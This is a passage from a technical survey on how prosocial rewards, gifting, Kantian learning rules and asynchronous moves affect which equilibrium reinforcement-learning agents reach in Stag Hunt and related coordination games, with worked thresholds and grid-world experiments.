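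If the other four agents are untrained and choose at random, each picks effort 1 or more with probability 5/6, so all four do with probability (5/6)⁴ = 0.48. All four pick effort 2 or more with probability (4/6)⁴ = 0.20. The first probability is just below the selfish agent's threshold of 0.5, so that agent moves toward effort 0. The prosocial agent's threshold is 0.3, which is low enough for effort 1 but not for effort 2, so it moves toward effort 1. The others also learn to choose low efforts, which makes high efforts rarer still. Once the group is at effort 1, a prosocial agent would move up to 2 only if each of the other four chose 2 or more at least 74% of the time.

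The next table gives the smallest A at which each further unit of effort pays off against four random players.

| Effort | Chance that all four others choose at least this | A needed by a selfish agent | A needed with half weight on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 16 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 81 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1,296 | 778 |

Prosociality cuts the required multiplier by 40% at every effort level, but each level requires a multiplier several times larger than the one before. Agents that cared only about the group's average would not reach much higher effort. With A = 2, they would need a probability of at least 0.1, a threshold that effort 2 meets but effort 3 does not. But in a two-player version with the same multiplier, a fully prosocial agent facing a random partner would choose effort 4 immediately.

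The same obstacle appears in smaller games. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) studies sampling error in policy gradients. The researchers wanted games where the gradient at a random starting policy points toward the best outcome. In most of the standard games they considered, it pointed away, because untrained agents are so unlikely to coordinate. They had to increase the reward for the best outcome, in three games from 4 to 5 for both players. The games they changed include the climbing game and the penalty game, two classic tests in which both agents already receive the same reward, so giving them a stake in each other's reward would change nothing.

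### Gifts between selfish agents

Prosocial rewards require a designer who can change what an agent is trying to maximise. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, leave the agents selfish and let them give reward to each other. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage, and also whether to give its partner a fixed amount, 10 points in most of the experiments. The giver loses that amount. Agents don't commit to anything in advance, unlike in the reward-sharing contracts that Willis and colleagues studied.

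In a one-shot game, giving is strictly dominated, meaning that it is worse than keeping, whatever the partner does. Both agents choose at the same moment, so a gift cannot influence the partner's choice in that round or earn a gift in return. Giving always lowers an agent's payoff by exactly 10, whether the agent hunts or forages. No equilibrium can therefore include a gift, and the game with gifts has the same pure equilibria as the game without them. The agents stop giving as they learn, so any benefit from giving has to come before they stop.

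Wang and colleagues tested this with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network stores the value estimates. They used h = 2 and c = m = 1 with three penalties, the mildest of which gives the running example. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 runs, each from a random start, that ended with every agent hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk (g = −10)** | 0.0% | 19.0% |
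| **Medium risk (g = −6)** | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| **Low risk (g = −2)** | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **Medium risk, three players** | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| **Medium risk, four players** | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| **Medium risk, ten rounds** | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most in the settings where selfish agents did worst. They helped less in larger groups, where every player played with every other player. Even in the best case, about 80% of runs ended without joint hunting.

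Wang and colleagues explain the gains as protection against risk. A gift of 10 turns a lone hunter's loss of 6 into a gain of 4, which makes hunting less risky early on. This can't be the whole mechanism in a one-shot game, because the giver doesn't know what its partner is about to do. A forager therefore receives a gift just as often as a hunter does, and the average difference in payoff between hunting and foraging stays the same. Wang and colleagues also mapped the basins of attraction using exact gradients, and found that gifts enlarged the basin for hunting. In that calculation, the gifts an agent receives drop out of its gradient, so the only effect of gifting left is the payoff the agent loses by giving.

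Losing reward by giving can still help agents learn to hunt, because of how they learn to stop giving. As an agent learns to keep its reward, it shifts most of the probability it had placed on giving to whichever action it already favours. Suppose two agents in the medium-risk game each hunt 80% of the time. This is below the 7/8 threshold, so without gifts both would drift into foraging. If each also starts out giving half the time, learning to stop giving raises their probability of hunting above 7/8 before they start to drift. Agents that mostly forage become more likely to forage, but in a risky game they would have ended up foraging anyway.

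With deep Q-learning, gifts of 10 points arrive more or less at random, and they are large compared with the 1 point that separates joint hunting from joint foraging. In the two-player one-shot games, about a fifth of the runs with gifts reached joint hunting at every penalty. Without gifts, the share ranged from none to a quarter, depending on the penalty. The gifts seem to have partly obscured the game's payoffs, which helps when those payoffs steer agents strongly toward foraging but not when they do so only weakly.

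Wang and colleagues explain the loss in the low-risk game similarly. Gifts double the number of actions, which makes exploration harder, and uncertainty about a partner favours the safe choice. When the penalty is small, there is little risk for gifts to offset. The loss of 3.4 percentage points is less than two standard errors, so some of it may be chance.

In the ten-round game, each agent sees the other's last action, and the proof that giving is dominated no longer applies. An agent could learn to make hunting conditional on its partner's giving, so new equilibria may appear. Wang and colleagues call the ten-round results preliminary. The one-shot results are also preliminary, because they come from a single learning algorithm and include no comparison with prosocial rewards. Riskier games needed larger gifts, so the size of the gift also has to suit the game.

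### Fair, evolved and Kantian objectives

More recent work has tried other ways to make agents take each other into account, but little of it tests which equilibrium learners reach. Xu and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a fairness objective, which is the logarithm of an agent's own payoff plus α times the logarithm of its partner's. They show that joint hunting remains an equilibrium at every α. Their experiments use a social dilemma about cleaning a river, so they don't show whether learners would select joint hunting over joint foraging.

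Their formula does imply that a fairness objective of this kind should lead to joint hunting less often than a plain prosocial reward with equal weights. Logarithms need positive payoffs, and adding 3 to every payoff in the running example gives h = 5, c = m = 4 and g = 1. Without logarithms, the threshold is still 0.75 for a selfish agent and 0.375 for one that counts both payoffs equally. With logarithms, the thresholds are 0.86 and 0.43. Concern for the partner halves the threshold either way, but the logarithm gives more weight to the loss from hunting alone and so makes every agent warier.

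*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* lets altruism evolve. In its Stag Hunt simulations, h is 3, m is 1 and g is 0, while c varies. Eventually every agent in the population is altruistic enough to cooperate with anyone. The threshold for a selfish agent rises from 1/3 when c is 1 to nearly 1 as c approaches 3, so the result covers some very risky games. But the agents play equilibrium strategies that depend on how altruistic their partner is, so they don't have to learn by trial and error that a partner will hunt, which is where trained agents usually fail.

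Training agents on a shared objective doesn't necessarily teach them to trust each other. In the group stag hunt from *Avalon-M1*, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% as the language model trained on collective rewards, and the group went from coordinating in nearly all of the three rounds to about half.

In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) change the learning rule but not the rewards. Their agents look for a Kantian equilibrium, in which each plays the action it would want everyone to play. Each agent estimates how much each action is worth when everyone takes it. After each round, it learns whether all the others chose the same action as it did, and updates its estimate for that action only if they did. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, all agents' estimates converge to the same correct values, provided that the agents keep trying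 every action together.

They didn't test a Stag Hunt, but in one the agents would learn only from rounds in which both hunt or both forage. The agents would therefore compare h with m and choose to hunt, whatever the penalty for hunting alone. An agent that hunted alone during training would still incur that penalty. In the weak-link game, the same rule would favour effort 5.

Independent agents in large groups seldom all choose the same action. Five players choosing effort levels at random all choose 5 about once in 7,776 rounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues simulated a fishery with five agents and eight possible catches. Agents that explored independently failed to learn the best common policy, and the fish stock lasted 5.4 months of a possible 12 on average. When the agents shared a random seed, so that they all tried the same action at the same time, the stock lasted the full year.

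The rule also works only if every agent follows it. If a partner always forages, a Kant-Q agent never experiences a joint hunt, so it never corrects its initial estimate of a joint hunt's value. If that estimate is high, the agent keeps hunting alone.

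## What changes in theory when the game unfolds over time

The theorem on prosociality compares two actions, either of which an agent can carry out immediately. In a Markov game, the agent has to learn how to hunt as well as whether to hunt. The theorem still applies if each agent chooses once, at the start, between a finished policy that hunts and a finished policy that forages. Mixing the two agents' rewards at every step is the same as mixing their long-run values, (1 − α)V₁ + αV₂, so the threshold formula works unchanged on a payoff table of those values. Agents that learn from scratch never face this choice, which affects what prosociality can do in several ways.

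### Building a payoff table from trained policies

Leibo and colleagues built such tables for Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase prey around a grid. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. They trained cooperative policies using a large distance and a large group bonus, and lone-wolf policies using a small distance and a small bonus. They then drew policies from the two sets and played them against each other in episodes of 1,000 steps until the average rewards in each cell settled. Some of the resulting tables were Stag Hunts and others were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

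Wolves cooperate to varying degrees, so the method needs cut-offs on some measure of behaviour. A policy between the cut-offs belongs to neither set and doesn't appear in the table.

The table also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues compared Wolfpack with Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn the harder policy, which is the aggressive one in Gathering, where agents must aim the beam at a moving rival, and the cooperative one in Wolfpack, where they must hunt with a partner.

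### Half-formed policies

As a constructed example, suppose that reaching the stag takes k correct moves in a row, that an agent that makes a wrong move goes back to foraging at no loss, and that neither agent can see the other. If an agent's partner makes each move correctly with probability q, the partner reaches the stag with probability qᵏ. The agent benefits from moving toward hunting only if qᵏ is at least p*, so q must be at least p* to the power 1/k. With the payoffs of the running example, the minimum values of q are:

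| Moves needed (k) | Two selfish agents | Two fully prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Two fully prosocial agents that start by making each move correctly half the time learn to hunt when k is 1. When k is 2, each reaches the stag only a quarter of the time, which is below the 3/8 threshold, so both learn to forage. Yet the payoff table for the finished policies is the same for every k.

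Small steps cause a further problem. Suppose k is 2, both agents have stopped making either move, and one agent's α is above α*, so hunting is the better policy for it whatever its partner does. Raising the probability of one move still changes nothing, because the agent never makes the other. The slope is therefore zero for both moves, and a policy-gradient learner stays where it is even though joint foraging is no longer an equilibrium.

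Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that policies that are not part of any equilibrium still affect the basins of attraction. In their grid-world Stag Hunt, for example, the stag chases the nearest agent, so untrained agents tend to meet it alone.

### Delay and discounting

Discounting makes a slow hunt less attractive. Suppose foraging gives a reward of 1 immediately, while the outcome of a hunt, good or bad, arrives k steps later. With γ = 0.9 and k = 3, joint hunting is worth 1.46 instead of 2, and the selfish threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.84. With k = 6, it rises to 0.97. Full prosociality still halves the threshold in both cases.

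At seven steps, joint hunting is worth only 0.96, less than foraging, so the game is no longer a Stag Hunt. A selfish agent always forages. Two fully prosocial agents can get stuck hunting, because neither wants to leave the other to hunt alone. If each is more than about 51% sure that its partner will hunt, both hunt and do slightly worse than if both had foraged.

In this example, more patient agents find hunting more attractive, but patience doesn't favour cooperation in every game. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. They suggest that this happens in Gathering because removing a rival benefits an agent only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed.

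### Agents that can see each other and turn back

In the one-shot game, an agent learns that it is hunting alone only after the stag has hurt it. On a grid, the agent may turn back when it sees that its partner hasn't come.

Add an approach step to the running example. Each agent either stays home and forages for 1, or walks toward the stag and looks for its partner. If the partner hasn't come, the agent turns back and forages, and the wasted trip costs it 0.2. Assume for now that two agents who both approach will then hunt. Approaching therefore pays 2 if the partner also approaches and 0.8 if it doesn't. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt with g = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 for a selfish agent and 1/12 for a fully prosocial one. (If every trip costs 0.2, including successful ones, the thresholds are 1/5 and 1/10.)

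The next table compares the two games, using exact gradient ascent from uniformly random starting probabilities of hunting or approaching.

| | Selfish: p* | Selfish: share that hunt | Fully prosocial: p* | Fully prosocial: share that hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game** | 3/4 | 13% | 3/8 | 72% |
| **With an approach step** | 1/6 | 94% | 1/12 | 99% |

Prosociality still halves the threshold, but the approach step has already removed most of the risk. With that step, making both agents prosocial adds about 4 percentage points, compared with 59 in the one-shot game.

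All of these results depend on the assumption that if both agents approach the stag, they will hunt it. Once there, they face almost the original game. Foraging now yields 0.8, and a selfish agent will hunt only if it is at least 70% sure that its partner will too. If both expect to forage once they reach the stag, neither has a reason to approach.

One argument for the assumption is forward induction, which means inferring what a player plans to do from the options it has already given up. An agent that approaches has given up a guaranteed payoff of 1 from staying home. If it planned to forage whether or not its partner came, it would get only 0.8, so it would have done better to stay home. A partner that sees it approach can therefore conclude that it plans to hunt, and should hunt too. The inference works only if the trip reduces the agent's payoff. Otherwise, an agent could approach with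 no intention of hunting and lose nothing.

Even among players who reason this way, the argument establishes only what happens after both have approached. Both staying home is still an equilibrium, so there is still a threshold.

The argument is weaker for learning agents, because an untrained agent walks to the stag by chance and its arrival reveals no plan. Suppose each agent approaches half the time and, if both have approached, hunts half the time. A selfish agent gets 0.6 on average by approaching and 1 by staying home. A fully prosocial agent gets a training reward of 0.65 for approaching and 0.95 for staying home. Under exact gradient ascent, both kinds of pair stop approaching before they learn to hunt reliably.

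Without the approach step, two fully prosocial agents that start from an even split would end up hunting. The step reverses that result because when one agent stays home, its partner now turns back before the stag can hurt it and loses at most 0.2. So with visibility, prosociality makes little difference once agents know how to hunt together, but visibility can also remove a prosocial agent's reason to learn how.

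### Memory of past play

A longer game also lets agents respond to what happened earlier. Memory makes cautious policies possible, and these can change the threshold, but it adds no outcome better than those already in a Stag Hunt.

Suppose that two agents play the one-shot game nine times without discounting. One policy always forages and earns 9. Another hunts in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Two agents with this second policy earn 18 each. If only one of them has it, that agent earns 3 points less in the first round than it would by foraging and ends up with 6. A selfish agent prefers the second policy when the probability that its partner also has it is above 3/(3 + 9) = 1/4, and a fully prosocial agent prefers it above 1/8. The thresholds for hunting in the one-shot game are 3/4 and 3/8. As with the approach step, an agent can test its partner while risking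 only a limited loss, although here the test is a real hunt.

### When agents move at different times

Economists have studied a related change, in which players can't all revise their actions at once. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, argue that players who move simultaneously can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because none of them can signal that they intend to leave it. In their main model, two players take turns, and each keeps its last action until its next turn. Their result covers pure coordination games, in which both players' payoffs are identical up to a change of scale. If the players are patient enough, every perfect equilibrium (one in which each player's plan is optimal after any history) reaches the best outcome and stays there.

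Two agents with α = 0.5 are in this position, because each trains on the average of the two rewards. In the running example, their training reward is 2 for joint hunting, 1 for joint foraging and −0.5 when only one of them hunts. An agent that stops foraging gets −0.5 for one turn, after which its partner follows and both get 2 from then on. This is worth more than foraging forever if the discount factor is above 0.6. Once both are hunting, neither can gain by threatening to go back to foraging, because carrying out the threat would hurt both equally.

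The result depends heavily on the payoffs being identical. Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, shows that if no two players have equivalent payoffs, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. If both agents in the running example have α = 0.49 instead of 0.5, each can guarantee itself only about 0.44. Joint foraging gives each a payoff of 1, so it is again an equilibrium outcome for very patient agents.

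Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, reply that results like Yoon's depend on fixing the payoffs first and then making the players as patient as necessary. If one instead first fixes a discount factor close to 1, every game sufficiently close to pure coordination has only equilibria with payoffs close to the best possible. For a designer with a given discount factor, α can therefore differ slightly from 0.5.

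Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, get further by considering only Markov perfect equilibria, in which a player's choice depends on the partner's current action and not on the earlier history. Each player gets chances to change its action at random times, at an average rate λ, and discounts the future at rate r. The ratio λ/(λ + r) is close to 1 when players are patient or can move often. Play always ends at joint hunting if and only if

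(h − c)/(m − g) > λ/(λ + r) > (m − g)/(h − g),

where at least one player must satisfy the left-hand inequality and at least one the right-hand one. The left-hand inequality means that a player would keep hunting for now even if it expected its partner to switch to foraging at the next chance. The right-hand one means that a player would start hunting alone if it expected its partner to follow.

Two selfish agents in the running example never satisfy the condition, because the ratio would have to be both below 1/3 and above 3/4. For a fully prosocial agent, the limits calculated from its training rewards are 5/3 and 3/5, so one such agent with a selfish partner is enough whenever the ratio is above 3/5. If players are very patient, any α above 1/3 is enough. This threshold is far below the one-shot α* of 1, because an agent that expects its partner to follow is willing to hunt alone for a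 while.

Ambrus and Ishii also study larger groups with two actions. For patient players in a symmetric game, the advantage of the better action, summed over every possible number of others who choose it, must be positive. In the five-player weak-link game with efforts of only 0 or 1, effort pays off in just one of the five cases, when all four others also make it. The multiplier A must therefore exceed 5 for selfish players. If every player puts half its weight on the group's average payoff, A must exceed 3, which is again a 40% reduction.

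With a deadline, even selfish players may coordinate on the outcome they all prefer. Dutta (2012), in *Coordination need not be a problem*, proves that asynchronous moves and a finite horizon together select that outcome. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, study two players who can revise their plans at random times before a deadline, when their last plans take effect. If one outcome is best for both players, it is the only equilibrium outcome. This result applies to a one-shot Stag Hunt preceded by such a planning phase.

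Grid worlds only partly resemble these models. Both agents usually act at every step, but an agent's position partly commits it, since walking away from the stag takes time. The larger difference is that players in the models know the game and foresee each other's responses, whereas an independent learner cannot discover that its partner will follow until the partner has started to do so.

### Learning rules that select among policies

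Other work studies which policies a learning process selects in the long run when agents occasionally deviate at random. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes learning rules with known long-run behaviour in one-shot games and extends them to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. It proves that, under standard assumptions, the policies selected in the long run inherit the selection properties of the one-shot rule.

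One family of rules selects the outcome with the highest potential. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, the potential of joint hunting minus that of joint foraging is

(h + m − g − c)(1 − p₁* − p₂*),

so these rules select joint hunting exactly when it is risk-dominant. In the running example, the difference is −2 for two selfish agents, −0.5 if one is fully prosocial and 1 if both are.

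For two fully prosocial agents, this result carries over to policies. Their shared value function is a potential, so the rules select the joint policy with the highest total reward, even if the game doesn't satisfy the Stag Hunt inequalities. If only one agent is prosocial, a Markov game may have no potential, so this guarantee no longer holds.

The same framework can also use rules that select Pareto-optimal equilibria, where no agent can gain without another losing. With such a rule, selfish agents would choose joint hunting over joint foraging without any change in their rewards. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) derives a similar effect from exploration. Its learning process favours equilibria that minimise exploration by the agent that explores most. If all agents follow the same rule for exploring less as their value rises, the process selects the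 equilibrium that is best for the worst-off agent. It therefore selects joint hunting when joint hunting gives each agent 2 and joint foraging gives each agent 1.

These results concern learning rules with particular properties, which ordinary policy gradient and Q-learning may lack. The results also describe the long run, which may be much longer than any training run.

### What the one-shot theorem would need

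Treating every policy as an action does not make the theorem for N actions apply, because the theorem requires any two actions to form a generalized Stag Hunt. On a 5 × 5 grid, two agents and a stag have 25³ = 15,625 possible arrangements. With four moves available in each, an agent has 4 to the power 15,625 deterministic policies, and the condition must hold for every pair of them. It fails for two policies that differ only in arrangements that never arise, because they always give the same payoffs.

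That failure is harmless, but a serious one can arise when there are several equally good ways to hunt. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues saw some wolves find each other first and then hunt together, while others found the prey and waited beside it. Two wolves with different habits might cooperate badly even though both are willing. In the simplest case there are two stags, and each agent gets 2 if both go to the same one and −2 if they split up. The agents' rewards are always equal, so α has no effect.

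Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about shared rewards in general. A central planner can find the highest value of a shared-reward game by treating it as a single-agent problem, but the solution doesn't determine which of several equally good joint actions each independent learner will choose. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, by Clifton and Riché, designers agree in advance on a measure of total welfare for their agents to maximise. This can settle the choice between joint hunting and joint foraging, but Clifton and Riché note that several policies may still tie for the best.

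Agents avoid these problems if they already know how to hunt and forage and only have to choose one for the whole episode. The theorem then holds in full if the four long-run values satisfy h > c ≥ m > g. For agents that start from random policies, small improvements in hunting must also increase their reward while both are still bad at it, and the four values don't determine whether this happens.

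## Grid-world experiments with prosocial rewards

In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer ran the first experiments on whether prosocial preferences affect which equilibrium learning agents reach in these games, and published them in 2018. They trained pairs of agents from random starting policies in four games with the structure of a Stag Hunt. Depending on the condition, neither, one or both agents were trained on a reward that included the other's. The risky policy takes many moves in all four games, so the agents had to discover it before they could settle on it.

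### The four games

Three of the games take place on a 5 × 5 grid, where each agent moves one square at a time up, down, left or right.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the grid holds a stag and two plants. An agent that walks onto a plant gets 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. If both agents are on the stag's square, each gets 5 points and the stag reappears at random. An agent that meets the stag alone receives a penalty, which Peysakhovich and Lerer varied. At every step the stag moves toward the nearest agent, but it cannot catch one that keeps moving away.

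In Harvest, plants sprout at random, with at most four on the board at a time. Each plant starts young, may mature, and lives for 20 steps on average. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whoever picks it. The risky policy is to leave young plants alone, since the partner may pick them. The Harvest experiments varied how long the plants stay young.

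The Escalation game starts with one marked square. If both agents step onto it together, each gets 1 point and an adjacent square lights up. Each further joint step earns both agents another point. When one agent steps off the path, the game ends and only the other agent loses points, equal to the number of joint steps so far times a fixed multiplier. The reward for another step therefore stays at 1 point while the penalty for being left behind grows.

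Escalation Pong turns the Atari game Pong into the same problem. Both players get 1 point for every hit. When a player misses the ball, the game ends and the other player, who would have won the point in ordinary Pong, receives a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far. The agents learn from the screen image, in which a patch at the centre grows brighter as the rally goes on.

### Training and results

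In the grid games, the policy was a small neural network that took the board as input and gave a probability for each move. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, updating it after every 64 episodes. Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest ran for 200,000 episodes with an average length of 250 steps, and Escalation ran for 500,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. The discount factor was 0.99, so a mature plant picked 15 steps from now is worth 1.72 points today, compared with 1 point for a young plant picked now. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agents also got a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, to stop them from settling too early on a poor policy. For Escalation Pong, they used a method that plays many games in parallel, and ran 380,000 games.

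The paper then compares the three kinds of pair by the original game payoff of the agent whose reward a designer could choose. Agents coordinated less as risk increased and more with prosocial rewards. In the paper's first version, a single prosocial agent earned more than a selfish one would have in all three grid games, though the effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt. The later version makes a more cautious claim, that one prosocial agent helped in Harvest but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt.

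### Why one agent was enough in Harvest

The theorem on α suggests why these two games differ. Suppose two agents are equally close to a young plant. If both wait, each eventually gets 2 points. If only one waits, the other takes the plant for 1 point and the waiting agent gets nothing. If both rush, each has an even chance of getting the point, for an average of 0.5. These payoffs form a generalized Stag Hunt with h = 2, c = 1, m = 0.5 and g = 0. The threshold is 1/3 for a selfish agent and 0 for a fully prosocial one.

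If the partner is about to rush, the pair gets 1 point from the plant whatever the agent does, so a fully prosocial agent loses nothing by waiting. If the partner waits, the agent does much better by waiting too. The agent can therefore learn to wait reliably before its partner does, and a selfish partner's best reply is then to wait as well.

In Markov Stag Hunt, by contrast, an agent that faces the stag alone barely helps its partner. The partner collects plants either way, so c roughly equals m, and hunting is worthwhile regardless of what the partner does only if the agent is completely selfless.

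Peysakhovich and Lerer also use Harvest to show that policies outside any equilibrium matter. They argue that lengthening the young stage leaves the payoffs of the two equilibria unchanged but reduces the number of policies that succeed in waiting for the plant to mature. A rough calculation supports the claim about waiting. An agent wandering at random stands on any particular square about one step in 25, so with two such agents, a young plant survives 5 steps about 66% of the time and 15 steps only about 29% of the time. The claim about unchanged payoffs is less secure. The plant's average lifetime is fixed at 20 steps, so a longer young stage means a shorter mature stage, and if the mature stage lasts only two or three steps, even two patient agents will often arrive too late.

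### A stag that arrives too soon

Peysakhovich and Lerer trace the weak result in Markov Stag Hunt to the stag's movement. The stag chases the nearest agent and usually reaches that agent while the partner is still elsewhere. The agent learns to flee before its partner arrives, so it never discovers the reward for a joint hunt.

Two untrained agents that wander at random share a square about 4% of the time, so an agent that meets the stag gets 5 points with probability 0.04 and incurs the penalty with probability 0.96. A selfish agent loses on average if the penalty is above about 0.21. A fully prosocial agent counts only half of its own loss, which doubles the limit to about 0.42, still far below the 5-point reward.

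The agents miss a simple policy, which is to stand together on one square and wait. They would then meet the stag about every three steps, for 5 points each time, far more than they could earn from plants. But neither agent gains by standing still unless the other is already beside it.

In the version where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt at all. A fleeing stag doesn't hurt them, but two untrained agents will rarely corner it by accident, so they have almost no successful hunts to learn from. A prosocial reward changes how much an agent values an outcome it has experienced, but it can't provide those first successful hunts.

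Selfish agents sometimes learn to cooperate when the penalties are mild. In the undergraduate thesis *The Evolution of Trust*, Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) rebuilt the three grid games as open-source software and trained selfish deep Q-learners on them. In the stag game, the agents first learned to collect plants while avoiding the stag. They improved little after that with a penalty of 0.5, but with a penalty of 1 their reward began to rise about halfway through the run, and Nesterov-Rappoport infers that they had started to seek out the stag. The graphs show only one run per setting, so they aren't evidence that a harsher penalty helps, but they do suggest that agents may eventually stop avoiding the stag if they keep exploring. In Harvest, the selfish agents learned to wait.

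### Escalation, one step at a time

Escalation has many equilibria because, for any streak length, both agents can plan to stop there and neither gains by changing its plan alone. The pair can therefore reach longer streaks gradually, moving from one equilibrium to the next, whereas Markov Stag Hunt requires a single large change.

Consider one step of the climb. The streak has reached length T, and each agent decides whether to continue or to leave. If both continue, each gets 1. If only one continues, it pays kT, where k is the penalty multiplier, and the other gets 0. Assume that both get 0 if both leave. Then h = 1, c = m = 0 and g = −kT, and the threshold for continuing is

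p* = (1 − α)kT / (1 + kT).

The required confidence that the partner will continue is kT/(1 + kT) for a selfish agent and half that for a fully prosocial one. With k = 0.9 and T = 10, these thresholds are 90% and 45%.

The calculation leaves out future steps. To include them, suppose that the partner continues with the same probability at every step. For a selfish agent, the threshold doesn't change. The agent can always leave without a penalty, and each later step is riskier than the current one, so if this step isn't worth taking, none of the later ones will be. But a fully prosocial agent also counts the penalty its partner receives when it leaves, and taking another step makes that eventual penalty larger. The last column of the table includes this effect, without discounting.

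| Streak length (k = 0.9) | Selfish | Fully prosocial, this step only | Fully prosocial, with later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

At a streak of 10, prosociality lowers the required confidence from 0.90 to 0.68. The one-step formula implies a larger drop, to 0.45. The benefit shrinks as the streak gets longer.

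The ladder also explains why payoffs in Escalation vary smoothly with risk and prosociality. A selfish agent does best to leave after 5 steps if its partner continues 80% of the time, after 10 steps at 90%, and after 22 at 95%. A slightly more dependable pair therefore stays together slightly longer and earns slightly more. The first joint step also carries no risk, because there is no streak to lose yet.

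Agents still have to find that first step. Nesterov-Rappoport's selfish agents made almost no progress in a low-risk version of Escalation for about 15,000 episodes. Over the next 5,000, their average reward rose to about 50 in episodes of 100 steps.

### Whether partners exploit a prosocial agent

Peysakhovich and Lerer name two drawbacks of prosocial rewards. The first is that a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent when part of a game is a social dilemma.

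*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tests a cooperative agent in repeated matrix games and a grid world. The agent estimates its partner's expected reward by evaluating the game from the partner's position, then adds that estimate to its own expected reward. It therefore acts on something close to a prosocial reward without observing what the partner receives. Its partner was a selfish agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method.

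In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 per round and its partner earned 3.7. Two PPO agents playing each other earned 1 each, so the cooperative agent would have done better by being selfish. In the repeated Stag Hunt, the cooperative agent earned 2.9 and its partner earned 3.8. Morri and colleagues describe both cases as exploitation. But two PPO agents earned only 2 each in the Stag Hunt, so the cooperative agent and its partner both did better than two selfish agents would have, although the cooperative agent's results varied widely between runs.

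"Exploitation" also poorly describes what the PPO agent did in the Stag Hunt. When the cooperative agent hunted, the PPO agent got 4 by hunting and 3 by foraging, so foraging lost it a point. If the cooperative agent always hunted, the PPO agent must have hunted about four-fifths of the time to average 3.8. Its foraging the rest of the time looks more like incomplete learning than a successful strategy. These results support Peysakhovich and Lerer's claim that a designer who cares only about one agent's payoff may still want to make that agent prosocial, provided that the game is a Stag Hunt.

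Morri and colleagues removed the remaining failures by having their agent also learn a hostile policy. The agent switched to this policy for a fixed number of steps whenever its partner fell too far short of the behaviour it expected from a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, this brought the pair's total to 7.98 out of a possible 8, even when both agents were learning together. Retaliation probably works here by making foraging less attractive. If the agent answers foraging with foraging, the partner gets 2 instead of 3, which doubles what it gains by hunting.

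The advantage of switching did not carry over to CleanUp-Lite, a game on a 4 × 5 grid in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Each apple is worth a point and cleaning earns nothing, so the agents need to divide the work. The pair's total was 14 for two PPO agents, 18 with an agent that always cooperated and 16 with one that switched. These averages come from five runs and have wide error margins, so the ranking is tentative. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation is less useful when the main difficulty is dividing the work, since an agent that is being punished can't clean.

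### Noisier rewards and slower learning

The second drawback, a noisier training reward, arises even when no agent exploits another. Suppose that n agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and that one agent is judging an action that affects only its own reward. If it trains on the average of all n rewards, it needs n times as many episodes as a selfish agent to judge the action equally well, or seven times as many in a group of seven. If it instead gives each of the six others a quarter of the weight it gives itself, it needs only about 38% more episodes than a selfish agent. These figures don't apply to actions that affect the other agents, because the others' rewards then carry useful information as well as noise.

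Later experiments fit this pattern. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained groups of PPO agents in nine grid games while varying how much each agent counted the others' rewards. In Clean Up, a larger version of the river game, the group earned nothing when each agent counted only its own reward. It earned 1,260 when each agent gave a co-player's reward a quarter of the weight of its own, 1,780 at half weight and 970 when all rewards counted equally. According to Guo and colleagues, the group earned less at equal weight because agents can't tell which of their actions produced a shared reward and because some let others do the work.

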